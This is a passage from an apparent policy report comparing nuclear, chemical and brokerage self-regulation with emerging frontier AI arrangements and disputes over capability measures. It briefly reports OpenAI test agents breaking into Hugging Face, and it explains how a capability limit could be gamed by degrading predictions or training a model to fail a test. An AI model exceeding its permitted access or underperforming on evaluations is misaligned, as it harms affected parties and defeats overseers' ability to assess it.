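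Plants have improved. Automatic emergency shutdowns have become much rarer since the 1980s, and the median plant can now deliver more than 93 percent of its maximum output. But INPO also reports that emergency shutdowns rose in late 2023 and early 2024, and that the industry is struggling to meet its target of halving the number of consequential equipment and operating failures from their 2021 level.

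It is much harder to say how much of the improvement is due to INPO. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger point out in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* that when nearly every company in an industry joins a programme at the same time, researchers have no outsiders to compare the members with. The NRC also tightened its rules after 1979, and from the late 1990s specialist companies with strong financial reasons to keep reactors running bought many of them from local utilities. In *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the US Nuclear Industry* (2020), even the industry's trade body, NEI, lists INPO as only one of several causes, along with the utilities themselves, a strong regulator and the regulator's decision to concentrate on the largest risks.

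Because INPO keeps its grades confidential, outsiders cannot check whether they predict trouble. INPO argues, plausibly, that plant staff speak frankly because they know their words will stay private. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that leaking acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor's lid, down to a thin inner lining. The corrosion had gone on for years, and neither INPO nor the NRC had caught it. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, has accused both bodies of inspecting some plants too gently and has asked whether INPO can be impartial when the industry pays for it.

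### A code without inspectors

In December 1984, gas escaping from a Union Carbide chemical plant killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India. Canada's chemical companies launched a programme called Responsible Care the next year, and the American trade association, then called the Chemical Manufacturers Association, adopted it in 1989. The industry needed to repair its reputation. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of it fell from 30 percent in 1980 to 14 percent in 1990, and most people did not distinguish one chemical company from another. Jennifer Nash, who has compared such programmes, observes that trade associations impose environmental codes only in industries that the public considers unsafe, untrustworthy or unable to control themselves.

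Chemical companies could also be harmed by one another's failures, but the system they built was much weaker. According to King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), members of the association had to adopt ten principles and six codes, which together contained more than 100 management practices. The codes specified practices but not results. One required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without specifying how much, so a company might comply by using less paper in its offices.

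Each company graded its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the result, but nobody from outside had to check it. The association could expel a member that persistently ignored the codes, but had never done so, partly because competition law limits the penalties that rivals can agree to impose on each other. One of its board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". No public agency enforced the codes, although federal pollution law applied to both members and non-members.

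### Did members pollute less?

Many chemical companies stayed out of the association, so researchers had the comparison group that the nuclear industry lacks. King and Lenox followed 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. By the end, 160 of those companies were members, and they owned roughly a third of the plants.

The study took each plant's emissions of 246 chemicals from a federal register and weighted them by toxicity. A pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol, because those are the amounts at which a spill requires emergency action under federal law. King and Lenox then estimated what a plant of the same size, in the same branch of the industry and the same year, would be expected to emit, and calculated

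relative emissions = actual weighted emissions − expected weighted emissions.

King and Lenox averaged this figure across each company's plants, giving larger plants more weight, and counted the company as improving if the average fell from one year to the next. Members were larger, better known and more polluting than other companies in the same branches. King and Lenox found no evidence that membership made companies improve faster. Members improved more slowly than non-members in one of their statistical models, but the difference was not statistically significant in another, which compares each company with itself over time.

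King and Lenox thought the programme might have helped companies with poor records hide them, because they could join, share in the other members' good name and feel less pressure to improve. But companies chose whether to join, which complicates the comparison. If those that joined already found it hardest to cut pollution, they would have improved slowly with or without the programme.

In *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) tried to remove this problem using data on 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001. They predicted membership from factors that would push a company to join but would not directly affect the plant under study. For example, if local regulators press Dow Chemical to clean up a plant in New Jersey, Dow has less to lose by joining because it must do some of the work anyway, but that pressure should not by itself change what Dow emits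 in Louisiana. They estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 percent. That is equal to about four years of progress, since pollution across all the plants was falling by about 4 percent a year.

That figure depends on the assumption that a company does not carry lessons from one plant to another. If Dow learned a cleaner process in New Jersey and used it in Louisiana, the method would attribute the change in pollution to the wrong cause. The size of the estimate is also uncertain. An earlier version of the study by Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, which used fewer plants, found no reduction in pollution per unit of activity, and only some of its calculations showed an increase, of 7 to 9 percent. Neither version found that the programme made members cleaner on average, nor did King and Lenox's study.

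The effect of membership on accidents may be different, since the same two economists found in a companion study that it reduced accidents at chemical plants over the same years. One possible reason is that an explosion costs the company money and makes the news, whereas few people notice somewhat higher routine emissions.

The industry responded to its critics. Its representative said in Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) that the association had replaced the old codes with a modern management system and introduced a security programme with outside verification. From 2005 every member needed certification by an independent third party, which *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* describes as a major structural change. The pollution estimates stop in 2001, so they are evidence against self-assessment but don't show whether certification works. Certifiers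 mainly examine how a company manages its risks, so a company could pass without meeting any particular limit on emissions.

### Brokers and compulsory membership

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) grew out of a brokers' association founded in 1939 under a law Congress passed in 1938. It took its present form in 2007 and oversees more than 3,000 firms. Almost any firm that trades securities for the public must belong to it, so a brokerage, unlike a chemical company, cannot escape the rules by resigning its membership.

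Member firms fund FINRA through fees. It writes rules on matters such as how brokers treat their customers, sends examiners to check compliance, and can fine, suspend or expel firms and bar individuals from the industry. According to Thomas (2026), its board has 12 public governors and 10 from the industry. A public governor may not have a material business relationship with a member firm. Thomas's paper, *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, is one of several recent proposals to copy the arrangement.

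The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, supervises FINRA. It reviews FINRA's rules and can add to or delete them. A firm that loses a disciplinary case can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC and finally to a federal court.

Critics say that FINRA is too lenient with the firms that fund it. Kahn (2026), in *A FINRA for AI?*, reports that Brad Bennett, a former head of enforcement, thought some large brokerages found it cheaper to pay an occasional fine of several million dollars than to comply. In 2021 FINRA fined the trading app Robinhood $57 million, the largest fine it had imposed up to that time. The fine was about 6 percent of Robinhood's revenue in the previous year, which was significant but did not threaten the company's survival.

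FINRA has also been slow to use some of its powers. It gained the right to label high-risk firms as "restricted", but did not apply the label to any firm in the first year. SLCG Economic Consulting identified at least 13 firms that it thought deserved the label. SLCG advises law firms in securities disputes, so it has a commercial interest in finding fault with brokers, but it based its list on public records of complaints and disciplinary cases.

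A majority of public governors is meant to prevent this kind of leniency. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, 2026) reports a continuing concern about "composition drift", in which the public governors acquire conflicts of interest and the board's priorities move away from the public's. FINRA's jurisdiction is also limited. Bernard Madoff's brokerage was a member, but he ran his fraud through an investment advisory business that FINRA had no authority to inspect. The SEC did have that authority, but missed the fraud despite repeated warnings.

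### Who may expel a firm

Expulsion is FINRA's most powerful penalty, because a firm that loses its membership can no longer deal with the public. This raises a problem under the US Constitution, because the private nondelegation doctrine bars Congress from letting a private body exercise government power unless a public agency controls how it does so.

In 2022 a FINRA panel ordered the expulsion of Alpine Securities, a small Utah broker, for charging customers unreasonable fees and misusing their money. While Alpine's internal appeal was pending, FINRA accused it of defying an interim order and began a faster proceeding to expel it immediately. Alpine sued, arguing that FINRA was exercising government power without proper government control.

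In *Alpine Securities v. FINRA* (2024), the federal appeals court in Washington barred FINRA from expelling Alpine until the SEC had reviewed the decision or the time for requesting a review had passed. Under the faster procedure, an expulsion would have taken effect before the SEC reviewed it, and the firm would probably have gone out of business while it waited. The court held that Alpine was likely to succeed in challenging expulsion before review, but it let FINRA's proceeding continue and did not rule that FINRA as a whole was unconstitutional. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in June 2025.

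The ruling was preliminary and concerned one penalty, but it suggests a problem for any private AI regulator in the United States. If such a body ordered a dangerous model off the market and the order threatened to ruin the developer, a government agency might have to review the order before it took effect. The agency would need enough expertise to decide within days, and the government's shortage of that expertise is one of the main reasons to create a private regulator.

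### Four conditions

The three cases differ in four respects that seem to matter: whether members suffer for each other's failures, whether anyone can inspect them, whether the penalty for a breach hurts, and whether a public authority is ready to step in.

| Condition | Nuclear operators | Chemical companies before 2005 | Brokers | Frontier AI developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared reputation | Strong | Strong | Moderate | Partial |
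| Ability to inspect | Peers on site | Self-assessment only | FINRA's examiners | As far as each developer permits |
| A sanction that hurts | Insurance costs, peer pressure and referral to the NRC | Expulsion, never used | Fines and loss of the right to trade | None that the industry can impose |
| Public authority in reserve | NRC | None behind the codes | SEC | In the EU; uncertain in the US |

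Three cases are too few to prove that all four are necessary, especially as nobody has isolated INPO's effect on safety. The chemical industry does show that a shared reputation is not enough. That reputation gave companies a reason to found a programme, but once they had a common badge, each could benefit from the badge without doing the work the programme required.

Frontier developers share a reputation only in part. A catastrophe involving one company's model could bring restrictions on all of them. But when the US government restricted models in the summer of 2026, it acted against one company at a time, and rivals could hope to win the restricted company's customers. A developer that never joined an industry association or accepted its rules, perhaps one in another country, could also damage the industry's reputation.

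They do not meet the second condition, because outside evaluators still need each developer's permission. Even with full access, evaluators would lack the settled methods that nuclear inspectors have. Nguyen and colleagues note that models outgrow the tests and may change after being tested. Using peer inspectors, as INPO does, would also be awkward. The Deepwater Horizon commission heard that oil companies might not want competitors' staff to see their technology, and AI developers have at least as much to protect. OpenAI and Anthropic have tested each other's public models, but this involved far less access than an INPO-style inspection, in which a competitor's staff would spend two weeks inside the laboratory.

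The third condition is also missing. A developer that lost its place in an industry association could keep selling its models. The nuclear operators' insurer makes cover depend on good safety grades, but no insurer does this for AI developers, and no law requires them to belong to an association to do business.

The last condition varies from place to place. The European Commission can step in within the EU. The US government has stopped models case by case, but no agency there has a standing duty to act when the industry fails to. Past experience suggests that this condition matters. The Deepwater Horizon commission recalls that in 2004 the SEC let the largest investment banks assess their own risks under a voluntary programme. Four years later, after several had badly misjudged the housing market, the SEC's chairman ended the programme and called it "fundamentally flawed". Kahn reports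 that the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio accepts voluntary AI testing as a pragmatic start but wants a precise plan for making it compulsory.

A statute could provide inspection rights, penalties and a supervising agency together, as the law on brokers does. It could not order developers to care about each other's safety, but it could give them a financial reason to, using an idea from nuclear liability law. If every frontier developer had to pay part of the damage from any one developer's accident, each would stand to lose money if its rivals tested their models carelessly.

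## What AI developers have agreed and how far they follow it

No federal statute binds AI developers in the United States, so their common practice consists mainly of safety frameworks that each company writes for itself and pledges that any company can withdraw. The frameworks have become similar, but it is much less clear that the companies act in similar ways.

### How far the frameworks agree

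At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks. The International AI Safety Report (2026), a scientific assessment backed by more than 30 countries, counted 12 companies that had published or updated one during 2025. Since January 2026, a California law has required the largest developers to publish a framework and comply with it. Each company still sets its own thresholds, and because it risks a fine for breaking its own promises, it has a reason to promise less.

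*Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) compares the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta with international risk management standards such as ISO 31000. Each framework names a few severe risks, sets thresholds for them, describes how the company tests its models, and explains how the results affect safeguards and release.

AI developers differ in who makes safety decisions. At Anthropic, a Responsible Scaling Officer and the chief executive judge whether certain safeguards are sufficient, and the officer shares plans with the board and with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that chooses some of the directors. OpenAI has a Safety Advisory Group and a board committee that provides oversight. Google relies on an AGI Safety Council, and Microsoft on its executive officers. Some of these differences arise because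 AI is the main business of Anthropic and OpenAI but only part of what Google, Microsoft and Meta do.

The frameworks also differ in what role they give outsiders and what prompts companies to involve them. Anthropic and Microsoft mention input from external experts, while OpenAI refers to third-party evaluations and stress tests. Most of the frameworks promise some transparency, but the companies decide how much to disclose.

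The most fundamental difference between the frameworks and the international standards is what "threshold" means. In the standards, risk combines how bad an outcome would be with how likely it is. The frameworks mostly set thresholds for what a model can do, and the companies often don't explain why they chose those levels or how a test score translates into likelihood and severity. Two companies can therefore both have a threshold for biological weapons without agreeing on how much risk is acceptable.

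The international standards also have gaps. ISO 31000 and its AI counterpart do not explicitly cover reporting serious incidents, though some developers' frameworks do, and risk standards rarely provide for outside testing. ISO reviews its standards every five years, whereas a developer can revise its framework at any time. Ziosi and colleagues recommend putting the developers' specific tests inside the standards' more systematic structure.

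### After a threshold is crossed

A threshold is useful only if reaching it triggers a response. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) finds that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all commit to withholding a model that lacks the required safeguards, and that each names who decides. But when a model reaches one company's threshold, it triggers only that company's response. The policies also sort dangers into separate categories and have no explicit plan for a danger that spreads between them, such as a cyberattack that disables safety procedures in a biological laboratory. They do not provide for a model that copies itself out of its developer's control but fails to improve itself.

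Rules about when to release a model also cannot prevent harm done during testing. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

Mengesha argues that companies will do too little to prepare for such failures because the burden falls on whoever slows down, while everyone shares the benefit. Uncertainty makes this worse. In laboratory experiments modelled on climate change, players must together contribute enough money to avoid a catastrophe. Contributions collapse when players don't know how much is enough, even among those who would prefer to cooperate. This follows the logic of the assurance game. The experiments didn't involve AI companies, so they are only indirect evidence of how those companies might behave.

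The proposed remedy is a Scenario Response Registry. A public authority would maintain a library of possible crises, chosen by an independent panel. Developers, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file a plan listing the triggers for action, the steps they would take and the resources they had set aside. The authority would compare the plans and identify gaps or conflicts. Companies with good plans might get easier access to public contracts or computing power, and a company that failed to act when its own trigger was met could forfeit a bond.

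This would coordinate companies without making them agree, because each could plan a different response as long as the others knew what it was. Companies may still resist, since a vague trigger gives them more freedom when they negotiate with regulators and rivals. A company that filed a promise to pause when a competitor's model failed a test could also face an antitrust lawsuit, unless the law that created the registry protected such promises. Somebody would also need the power to collect the bond. Mengesha thinks transparency alone might improve coordination substantially, which is plausible if the companies mainly need reassurance, but not if they gain by cheating.

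### Similar wording and similar conduct

The clearest evidence of how companies behave comes from changes to their own rules. *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* (Thomas, 2026) gives two examples. Anthropic dropped a guarantee about the safety of its new models and said that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead". Under the same competitive pressure, OpenAI cut the time it spent on safety tests before release. Anterola and colleagues predicted this kind of pressure from the companies' incentives, and Anthropic's explanation is direct evidence for it. However, a company that wanted to drop a burdensome promise for other reasons could also blame its competitors.

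Mengesha notes that Anthropic's framework allows it to lower its required safeguards if another developer passes a capability threshold without them. OpenAI added a similar clause to its own framework in April 2025. Conditional commitments could help developers out of an assurance game, but these clauses allow a company to weaken its safeguards if a rival abandons its own.

A single company's record can be mixed. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) cites a New York Times report that OpenAI ignored staff concerns about security months before the Hugging Face break-in. Company emails showed executives calling for faster testing, which then went ahead without adequate security checks. Yet OpenAI paused some of its work on Astra in August. The Associated Press story *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*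 (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that the company also halted the rollout of a new model on 28 September over safety concerns. Cases like these become public through leaks or companies' own announcements, so they can't show how often developers follow their rules.

### The Frontier Model Forum and two designs for a regulator

Developers already have an organisation that could keep such a record. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. It publishes guidance on managing severe risks, and in 2025 its members agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. Thomas wrote in April 2026 that every major frontier developer except Elon Musk's xAI belonged to it. But the Forum has no legal authority, no company has to join, and no government agency supervises it.

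Thomas wants to turn the Forum into the AI industry's equivalent of FINRA, the brokers' regulator. Congress would create a supervising agency and require every developer above certain levels of computing power, revenue or research spending to join the Forum. The agency would recognise the Forum as the industry's self-regulatory organisation, and members' fees would fund it. Each member would have a seat on the board, alongside independent directors approved by the agency. Companies could lend their safety researchers to the committees that write the audit rules, because those researchers know things about the models that officials do not.

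The design is meant to keep rules up to date without giving the industry final say over them. Major rules would go through public comment and need the agency's approval, which the law would require within months. Minor changes, such as a new version of a test, would take effect immediately, but the agency could suspend them later.

Thomas illustrates this with a model that scores above a set level on a biological test. Its developer would have to run further tests and submit the results before release. If it released the model without doing so, the Forum could suspend the model and impose a fine, and the agency might be able to sue if the Forum did nothing. After *Alpine Securities*, a suspension that threatened to ruin the company might have to wait for the agency's review.

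Compulsory membership is meant to end the pressure to cut corners, because no member could win customers by testing less. But it works only among companies the law covers, so a Chinese developer, or an American one just below the size limits, could still release sooner. Thomas also plays down the risk that large companies would write rules to keep out newcomers, arguing that building a frontier model already costs billions of dollars. This is a fair point about the cost of compliance, but members could also exclude competitors by requiring a method only they use or restricting the release of open weights.

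In July 2026 Demis Hassabis proposed an American organisation on the same model to test the most powerful systems before release. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) quotes him as saying that most of the funding should probably come from industry, since it would need highly paid experts and a great deal of computing power. Later that month Nguyen and colleagues thought that the industry and the Trump administration could soon converge on a regulator of this kind.

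### The planned Standards Authority

In September, The Information reported in *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* that the three companies planned to create a standards body without government oversight. They hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027 and had provisionally named it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had earlier planned to include the government. The White House considered a regulator that it would run jointly with industry, and officials drafted an executive order. The draft did not win enough support inside the administration, according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026). *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李), a Chinese-language summary of the same reporting, attributes the delay to public opposition from Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen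 Huang of Nvidia. The White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before it became more involved. Zuckerberg had also reportedly advised President Trump against an industry standards body (Gold, 2026, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*).

The Authority would support outside testing before release, write rules for reporting safety and security incidents, specify how developers should carry out their existing voluntary promises, and set qualifications for independent auditors. The working group had not decided whether the Authority should test models itself, or how it would divide that work with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which already does such tests. Some members thought the Center lacked the resources to keep up. No one has said what the Authority could do to a company that broke its rules.

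The plan takes FINRA as its model but omits compulsory membership and a federal supervisor. Without legal backing, the Authority would at first be more like the chemical industry's programme than like FINRA.

The Authority could still gain considerable power over evaluators. If developers hired only auditors it had approved, evaluators would depend on it much as Slovak judges depended on their judicial council. Two possible safeguards are to let a separate body approve auditors and to give rejected evaluators a right of appeal outside the industry.

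Membership is also unsettled. 李 writes that the Authority's first round of assessments would probably leave out Meta and many developers of open models, but that they could come under its standards if their models became capable enough. The Authority would itself set that threshold. Critics, including the Canadian developer Cohere, fear that this would let three companies set the terms on which others may compete. The Straits Times reports that Cohere's chief executive accused the dominant American laboratories of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. Cohere competes with those laboratories, but its question about who writes the rules still deserves an answer.

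OpenAI publicly confirmed in mid-September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on the idea. The details of the Authority's tasks and powers come from unnamed people. The companies had not announced its launch by early December.

### Specifications for checking compliance

Any standards body would need assessors who check the same things. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* describes one attempt to achieve this, the Appia Foundation, which OpenAI helped found and the non-profit Linux Foundation hosts. Appia plans to turn international standards and established frameworks into detailed criteria that outside assessors can apply. The criteria are modular, so assessors can check one part of a system at a time. For instance, a hospital buying an AI product might reuse evidence from an earlier assessment of the underlying model and commission a new assessment of only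 the product.

OpenAI has also set out what an evaluation should disclose, including the exact system tested, the tools it could use, the methods used to draw out its abilities, and the checks on the results. These details differed when the American, British and Singaporean institutes got different scores from the same model. If evaluators reported them in a common form, outsiders could at least tell whether two results were comparable.

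Specifications like these would make mutual recognition easier, because a regulator could see how a foreign assessor had reached its finding. They would not settle how dangerous a model is allowed to be. A developer could meet every criterion for a well-documented test and still set a risk threshold that its rivals considered reckless.

### The Joint Commitment

Five days after the news of the Standards Authority, developers signed a different agreement at the White House, the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, dated 29 September 2026. The signatories were President Trump, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Elon Musk for xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Zuckerberg had drafted the text and circulated it beforehand (Stan, 2026, *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*).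 Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, and the heads of Microsoft were at the same lunch as the signatories, but neither company signed.

The one-page text commits each company to four layers of control, which Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* quotes:

- Internal controls monitor the abilities and alignment of models during training and use, particularly in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and keep models from breaking into other systems.
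- An internal team makes sure that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work as intended.
- An independent committee of the board of directors oversees the process and receives reports from the other three layers.

The commitment is voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding", but Duball notes that nobody announced a way to enforce it. The text says it may make sense to turn the steps into law over time, and Amodei has since outlined legislation that would require outside testing. Rugaber and colleagues point out that the companies were already doing some of what they promised, or had promised it before.

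The commitment had no timetable until 3 December, when the companies agreed on one with the Super Intelligence Force, the government's AI task force. Stan (2026) lists the dates in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

| By the end of | What each company has promised |
|---|---|
| December 2026 | A team of its own staff to watch over model safety; an outside auditor under contract; a published plan, with dates, for building technical safeguards |
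| January 2027 | Minimum company standards for those safeguards; if possible, a meeting at which a committee of independent directors checks compliance |

The dates make the pledge easier to check. On 1 January anyone will be able to ask each company who its auditor is. It will be harder to find out what the auditor saw, because the auditor reports to a committee of the company's own board. The companies have set no deadline for finishing the audits. They also have to hire an auditor a month before their minimum standards are due, so some auditors may start work without a standard to apply.

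Each company sets those minimum standards internally, so all six could meet the deadline with different standards. The commitment describes how to manage danger but does not specify a level at which a company must stop. Certification in the chemical industry has the same limitation.

Separate auditors have some advantages. One auditor's mistake would not affect all six companies, and no auditor's finding would oblige a competitor to pause, which avoids the riskiest kind of antitrust case. But results from six auditors using six sets of standards will be hard to compare. The Authority or Appia could supply a common method, if the auditors chose to use it.

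Anthropic, Google and OpenAI are the only companies involved in all three of the Forum, the planned Authority and the Joint Commitment. Microsoft and Amazon belong to the Forum but did not sign the commitment. xAI signed it but had not joined the Forum as of April. Meta belongs to the Forum and signed the commitment, but would probably be outside the Authority at first. No Chinese developer takes part in any of the three.

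### A dispute over a common yardstick

None of these arrangements gives developers a common number for comparing their models. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that on 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that the leading laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would change over time, and a company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. Altman and Brockman suggested perplexity as a possible common measure, an idea from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

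Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word, and assigns a probability to each token that might come next. If it gave the tokens that actually came next the probabilities p₁ to pₙ, then

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n).

Suppose a passage has four tokens and the model gave them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 and 1/8. Their product is 1/256, so the perplexity is the fourth root of 256, which is 4. On average, the model's uncertainty was the same as in a choice among four equally likely tokens. A better predictor has a lower perplexity.

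The measure is attractive because a computer can calculate it without human graders, it works on almost any text, and it has usually fallen steadily as developers trained larger models on more data. It also changes in small steps, whereas a model may suddenly go from failing a practical test to passing it.

Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to collaborate, so he was open to finding a common measure. But he argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, that it is easy to game, and that relying on it would push laboratories towards more reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for achieving a result.

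Two models with the same perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, could pose very different dangers. Developers start with a model that predicts text, then use reinforcement learning to make it better at tasks such as programming, and give it tools and more time to reason. These changes can make a model much better at breaking into computers without improving its predictions of ordinary text, and the additional training can even make those predictions worse.

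Perplexity also has no obvious level that corresponds to human ability. *Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction* (Shlegeris et al., 2022) found that people were worse at predicting the next token than even fairly small models of the time, although those models were far less capable than people at most kinds of work. Developers would have to use other evidence to decide how far a model with a given perplexity surpasses humans.

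Gaming the measure could take very little effort. Companies normally want their models to do well on tests, but a limit on ability would give them a reason to make a model look weak. A developer could mix the model's predictions half and half with random guesses from a large vocabulary. This would roughly halve each probability in the example above and raise the reported perplexity from 4 to about 8, without making the underlying model any less capable.

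Even honest companies could report different figures for equally good predictions. If another model divided the same passage into two longer tokens and gave the whole passage the same probability of 1/256, its perplexity would be the square root of 256, or 16. A common standard could solve this by measuring per character instead of per token. It would also have to specify the text, preferably text that no company had seen, since a model more easily predicts a passage it has memorised.

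Kaplan's objection about training would remain even with better rules for calculating perplexity. A company that reached a limit on text prediction alone could keep making its models more capable through reinforcement learning. That could make them more dangerous, because a model that learns from rewards may find ways to earn them without doing what its developers intended. Limiting predictive ability might still slow progress, as OpenAI could argue, because later training builds on it. But the limit would also need a second measure for what developers add in that later training.

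Developers or regulators could share three quite different kinds of measure: perplexity, a test of a dangerous skill such as the Virology Capabilities Test, and the estimate of expected harm that Anterola and colleagues propose for cyberattacks.

| Measure | How closely it follows the danger | Would two testers agree? | How a developer could game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | Loosely | Yes, with the same text, units and access to the model's predictions | Blur the predictions |
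| Test of a dangerous skill | Closely, for that skill | Mostly, if they use the same settings | Train the model to fail the test |
| Expected harm | Closely, if the estimates are right | Often not, because the inputs are uncertain | Choose favourable estimates |

A good shared measure has to do reasonably well in all three columns, and companies must be able to meet it without making their models more dangerous in some other way. Testers agree most closely when they measure perplexity, but it is the worst guide to how dangerous a model is. The reverse is true of expected harm. Tests of dangerous skills come closest to a compromise, but developers would need many of them and would have to replace them as models improved.

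Anthropic's published figures are a start, but perplexity figures that two companies calculate for themselves will not settle the argument. An outside institute could measure the perplexity of both companies' models on the same unpublished text, then give the models the same tests of hacking and biological skills. If models with similar perplexity got very different results on those tests, Kaplan would be right that perplexity is too crude to serve as a limit.

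## Capture by companies, governments and funders

OpenAI and Anthropic may each sincerely believe in the standard it prefers and also gain if its rivals accept that standard. Such mixed motives are normal when companies help set standards. They become a problem when they lead to capture, the steady diversion of a standards body's decisions from the public interest.

### What a charge of capture has to prove

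A company that sends a regulator its test results and argues for a higher threshold is exerting ordinary influence, and so are critics who argue for a lower one. A regulator may agree with a company because the company is right. It can also rely on industry expertise without being captured. The people who know most about a frontier model usually work for the company that built it, so a regulator that refused to consult them would write worse rules. Relying on them becomes dangerous when the regulator has no way to check what they say.

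George Stigler's *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) is the classic account of why regulators end up serving industry. A state can bar newcomers from a market or hold back a rival product, which no company can lawfully do alone. A few companies can gain a great deal from these powers, so they pay for lobbyists and campaigns. The public bears the cost, but each person's share is so small that few people find it worth resisting. Stigler concluded that industries generally acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit. One of his tests used the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s, when trucks were taking business from the railways. Limits were looser where farmers owned more trucks, and where railways mainly carried freight over distances too long for trucks to compete.

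Daniel Carpenter and David Moss argue in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013) that proving capture takes more than showing that a rule helps a company, an inference readers may draw from Stigler's theory. In their view, anyone who alleges capture should first say what the public interest required, then show that the industry deliberately acted to move policy away from it and that policy did move towards the industry's interest. Carpenter and Moss add that industries can capture a regulator in order to weaken its rules. This matters in AI because some companies want a federal licensing system and others want to prevent one.

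### Where the pressure comes from

A large company can benefit from a rule that costs it money if the rule hurts its rivals more. If every developer had to spend $5 million a year on audits, the cost would be 0.05 percent of revenue for a company that takes in $10 billion, but 25 percent for one that takes in $20 million. Applying the rule only to the largest developers removes most of this advantage.

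A government that controls appointments can capture an institution without help from industry, as Poland's government did with the country's judicial council. An AI institute faces the same risk if a minister can replace its director at will and wants domestic developers to beat foreign competitors. Fixed terms and shared control over appointments would reduce this risk, but changing how the institute is funded would not.

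Funders can influence a body by threatening to stop paying. The threat is greatest when one source provides most of the money and can withdraw it after an unwelcome report. FINRA's members pay for their own regulator, but they cannot stop paying and stay in business, so their hold over it is weaker than a client's hold over a hired auditor. Charitable donors have their own interests too. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former policy chief, founded the institute AVERI to promote independent audits of AI companies. Its funders, according to a profile in Fortune (2026), include several philanthropic groups and the AI Underwriting Company, which would gain if more developers needed certification. AVERI has also accepted donations from current and former employees of frontier developers, though not from executives.

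Officials and evaluators can also come to share the industry's views without anyone paying them. The legal scholar James Kwak calls this cultural capture and says it happens because people tend to trust those they identify with, look up to or know socially. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) describes such ties at METR, the evaluator that investigated the Hugging Face break-in. One lead investigator is married to Paul Christiano, who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation, and an Anthropic employee recently left to work at METR. METR replies that it takes no money from frontier laboratories and that Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended. AI companies and safety officials add that the field has always been small and that people from the laboratories are well suited to judging models.

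*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because the independence rules for accountants would probably disqualify METR, it has too few staff, and Anthropic can revoke any authority it grants. The last problem would remain even if nobody at METR knew anyone at Anthropic. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also houses some of those employees. These ties create an opportunity for bias, but by Carpenter and Moss's test a critic would still have to show that METR softened a finding because of them. Because friendships leave few written records, this would be hard to show even if it had happened.

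### Many bodies or one

Coordination without a central authority spreads decisions over many bodies. This can make capture harder, because a company has more bodies to win over, or easier, because each body is weak and the company can choose the most lenient one. Which effect is stronger depends largely on how the bodies' decisions combine.

Suppose a developer has a 30 percent chance of winning over any one body, and that success with one has no effect on its chances with the others. If five bodies must all approve its model, the chance that it wins over every one of them is

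0.3⁵ ≈ 0.002, or about 0.2 percent.

If the developer needs only one approval and can try all five, the chance that at least one gives way is

1 − 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.83, or 83 percent.

Having many bodies therefore protects against lenient decisions if each has a veto and faces different pressures. Even if splitting authority makes each body weaker, five bodies with vetoes are still safer than one strong body unless the chance of winning over each rises above about 79 percent. But if the same government or foundation funds all five, a developer may need to influence only that funder.

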